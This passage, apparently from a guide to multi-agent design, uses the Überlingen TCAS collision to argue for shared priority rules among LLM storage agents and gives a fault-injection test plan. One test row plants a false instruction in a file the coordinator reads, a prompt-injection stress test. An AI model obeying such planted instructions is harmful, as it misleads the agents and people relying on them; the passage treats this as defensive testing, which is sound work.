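Either plan alone would have sent the aircraft in different directions. The controller's plan came too late to ensure the required distance between them, but combining the plans was worse than following either one, because it sent both aircraft down together.

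The Tupolev's crew noticed the conflict. A copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, and the pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. Six seconds after the TCAS instruction, the pilot flying pulled back on the controls and the descent stopped getting steeper. Then the controller repeated his order and the pilot pushed forward. The controller didn't know that TCAS had issued any instructions, because the units had no active link to the ground. He also said the other aircraft was on the Tupolev's right when it was on the left.

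The two crews had different rules. The Tupolev's manual called air traffic control the most important means of avoiding collisions and TCAS an additional one, although another passage prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control but also told pilots to follow TCAS when the two conflicted. The Boeing operator's rules clearly told crews never to manoeuvre against TCAS. According to the FAA account, the investigators concluded that each crew acted as it had been trained to.

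This kind of conflict had happened before. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, was already preparing its *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002) when the aircraft collided. The bulletin describes earlier incidents, including one in which a controller gave an instruction opposite to the one from TCAS.

The BFU called for a rule that pilots must follow TCAS instructions even if a controller contradicts them. It also recommended clearer manuals, simulator training, and a link that shows controllers the instructions TCAS has given the crews. The rule would have helped the Tupolev's crew even if TCAS's instructions were no better than the controller's, because it settles which plan both crews follow.

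The same conflict can arise between storage agents if a planner tells both to use X and an engineer then tells only agent B to use Y. Both agents' prompts therefore need the same rule about whose instruction has priority. TCAS has priority because it acts last, with only seconds left, and instructs both aircraft. The planner shouldn't always have priority, since an engineer may have information that the planner lacks. But the engineer should put the correction in the shared record, where both agents will read it, and never send it to one agent alone.

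A coordinator should also watch what the agents do. The version of TCAS on these aircraft could reverse its instructions during an encounter, but it kept telling the Tupolev to climb until the collision, even though both aircraft were descending at nearly the same rate. A planner that sees agent A committing code for plan Y should stop sending it tasks for plan X.

### A test plan

A designer can cause most of these failures deliberately, on a copy of the system where they do no harm.

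| Test | How to run it | What the agents should do |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | Stop the coordinator before it issues a plan, and in another run halfway through the job | Keep the recorded plan, or use the default if there is none |
| Delay | Deliver the plan to one agent after the deadline | Follow the shared record and ignore the late message |
| Duplicate | Send every instruction twice, and start a second coordinator with an old term number | Do each task once and reject the old term |
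| Corrupt | Change the plan in one agent's message, and hide a false instruction in a file that the coordinator reads | Notice that the message differs from the record, and refuse a plan that fails its checks |
| Contradict | Have a person give one agent a different plan | Apply the same priority rule as the other agents |

Tests should measure at least the match rate, obedience and recovery time. The match rate is the share of runs in which all agents follow compatible plans. Obedience is the share of instructions that an agent follows, compared with how often it would have made the same choice without them. Recovery time is the time from the start of a fault until all agents are working on one plan again, and it affects availability. A coordinator that runs for 49 hours between failures and takes an hour to recover is available 98% of the time, and cutting recovery to six minutes raises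 that to 99.8%.

The designer should also check whether discussion improves the agents' answers. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) measures this by comparing the agents' average accuracy before they communicate with their accuracy after six rounds, and reports strong and weak agents separately. It counts weak but honest agents as faulty, which is sensible because a confident mistake can mislead the others as badly as a lie. If the strong agents get worse while the weak ones improve, the designer may do better to weight the agents' first answers and skip the discussion.

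Ten successes in ten runs are weak evidence that a system is reliable, because one that works only 74% of the time would produce them about one time in twenty. To show with 95% confidence that the match rate is above 98%, a designer needs about 150 runs without a failure. Most of these runs can be simulated jobs if the agents use the same models and prompts as in real work.

Some test runs should combine faults. On the night of the collision, the Zurich centre's visual conflict alarm and main telephone lines were off for maintenance, and a defect had disabled the backup line. A second controller was resting, a practice managers had tolerated for years. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but couldn't reach Zurich by phone. Each safeguard might have passed a test on its own. The equivalent test for the storage agents is to stop the planner while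 the shared record is unreachable and confirm that both agents stop.
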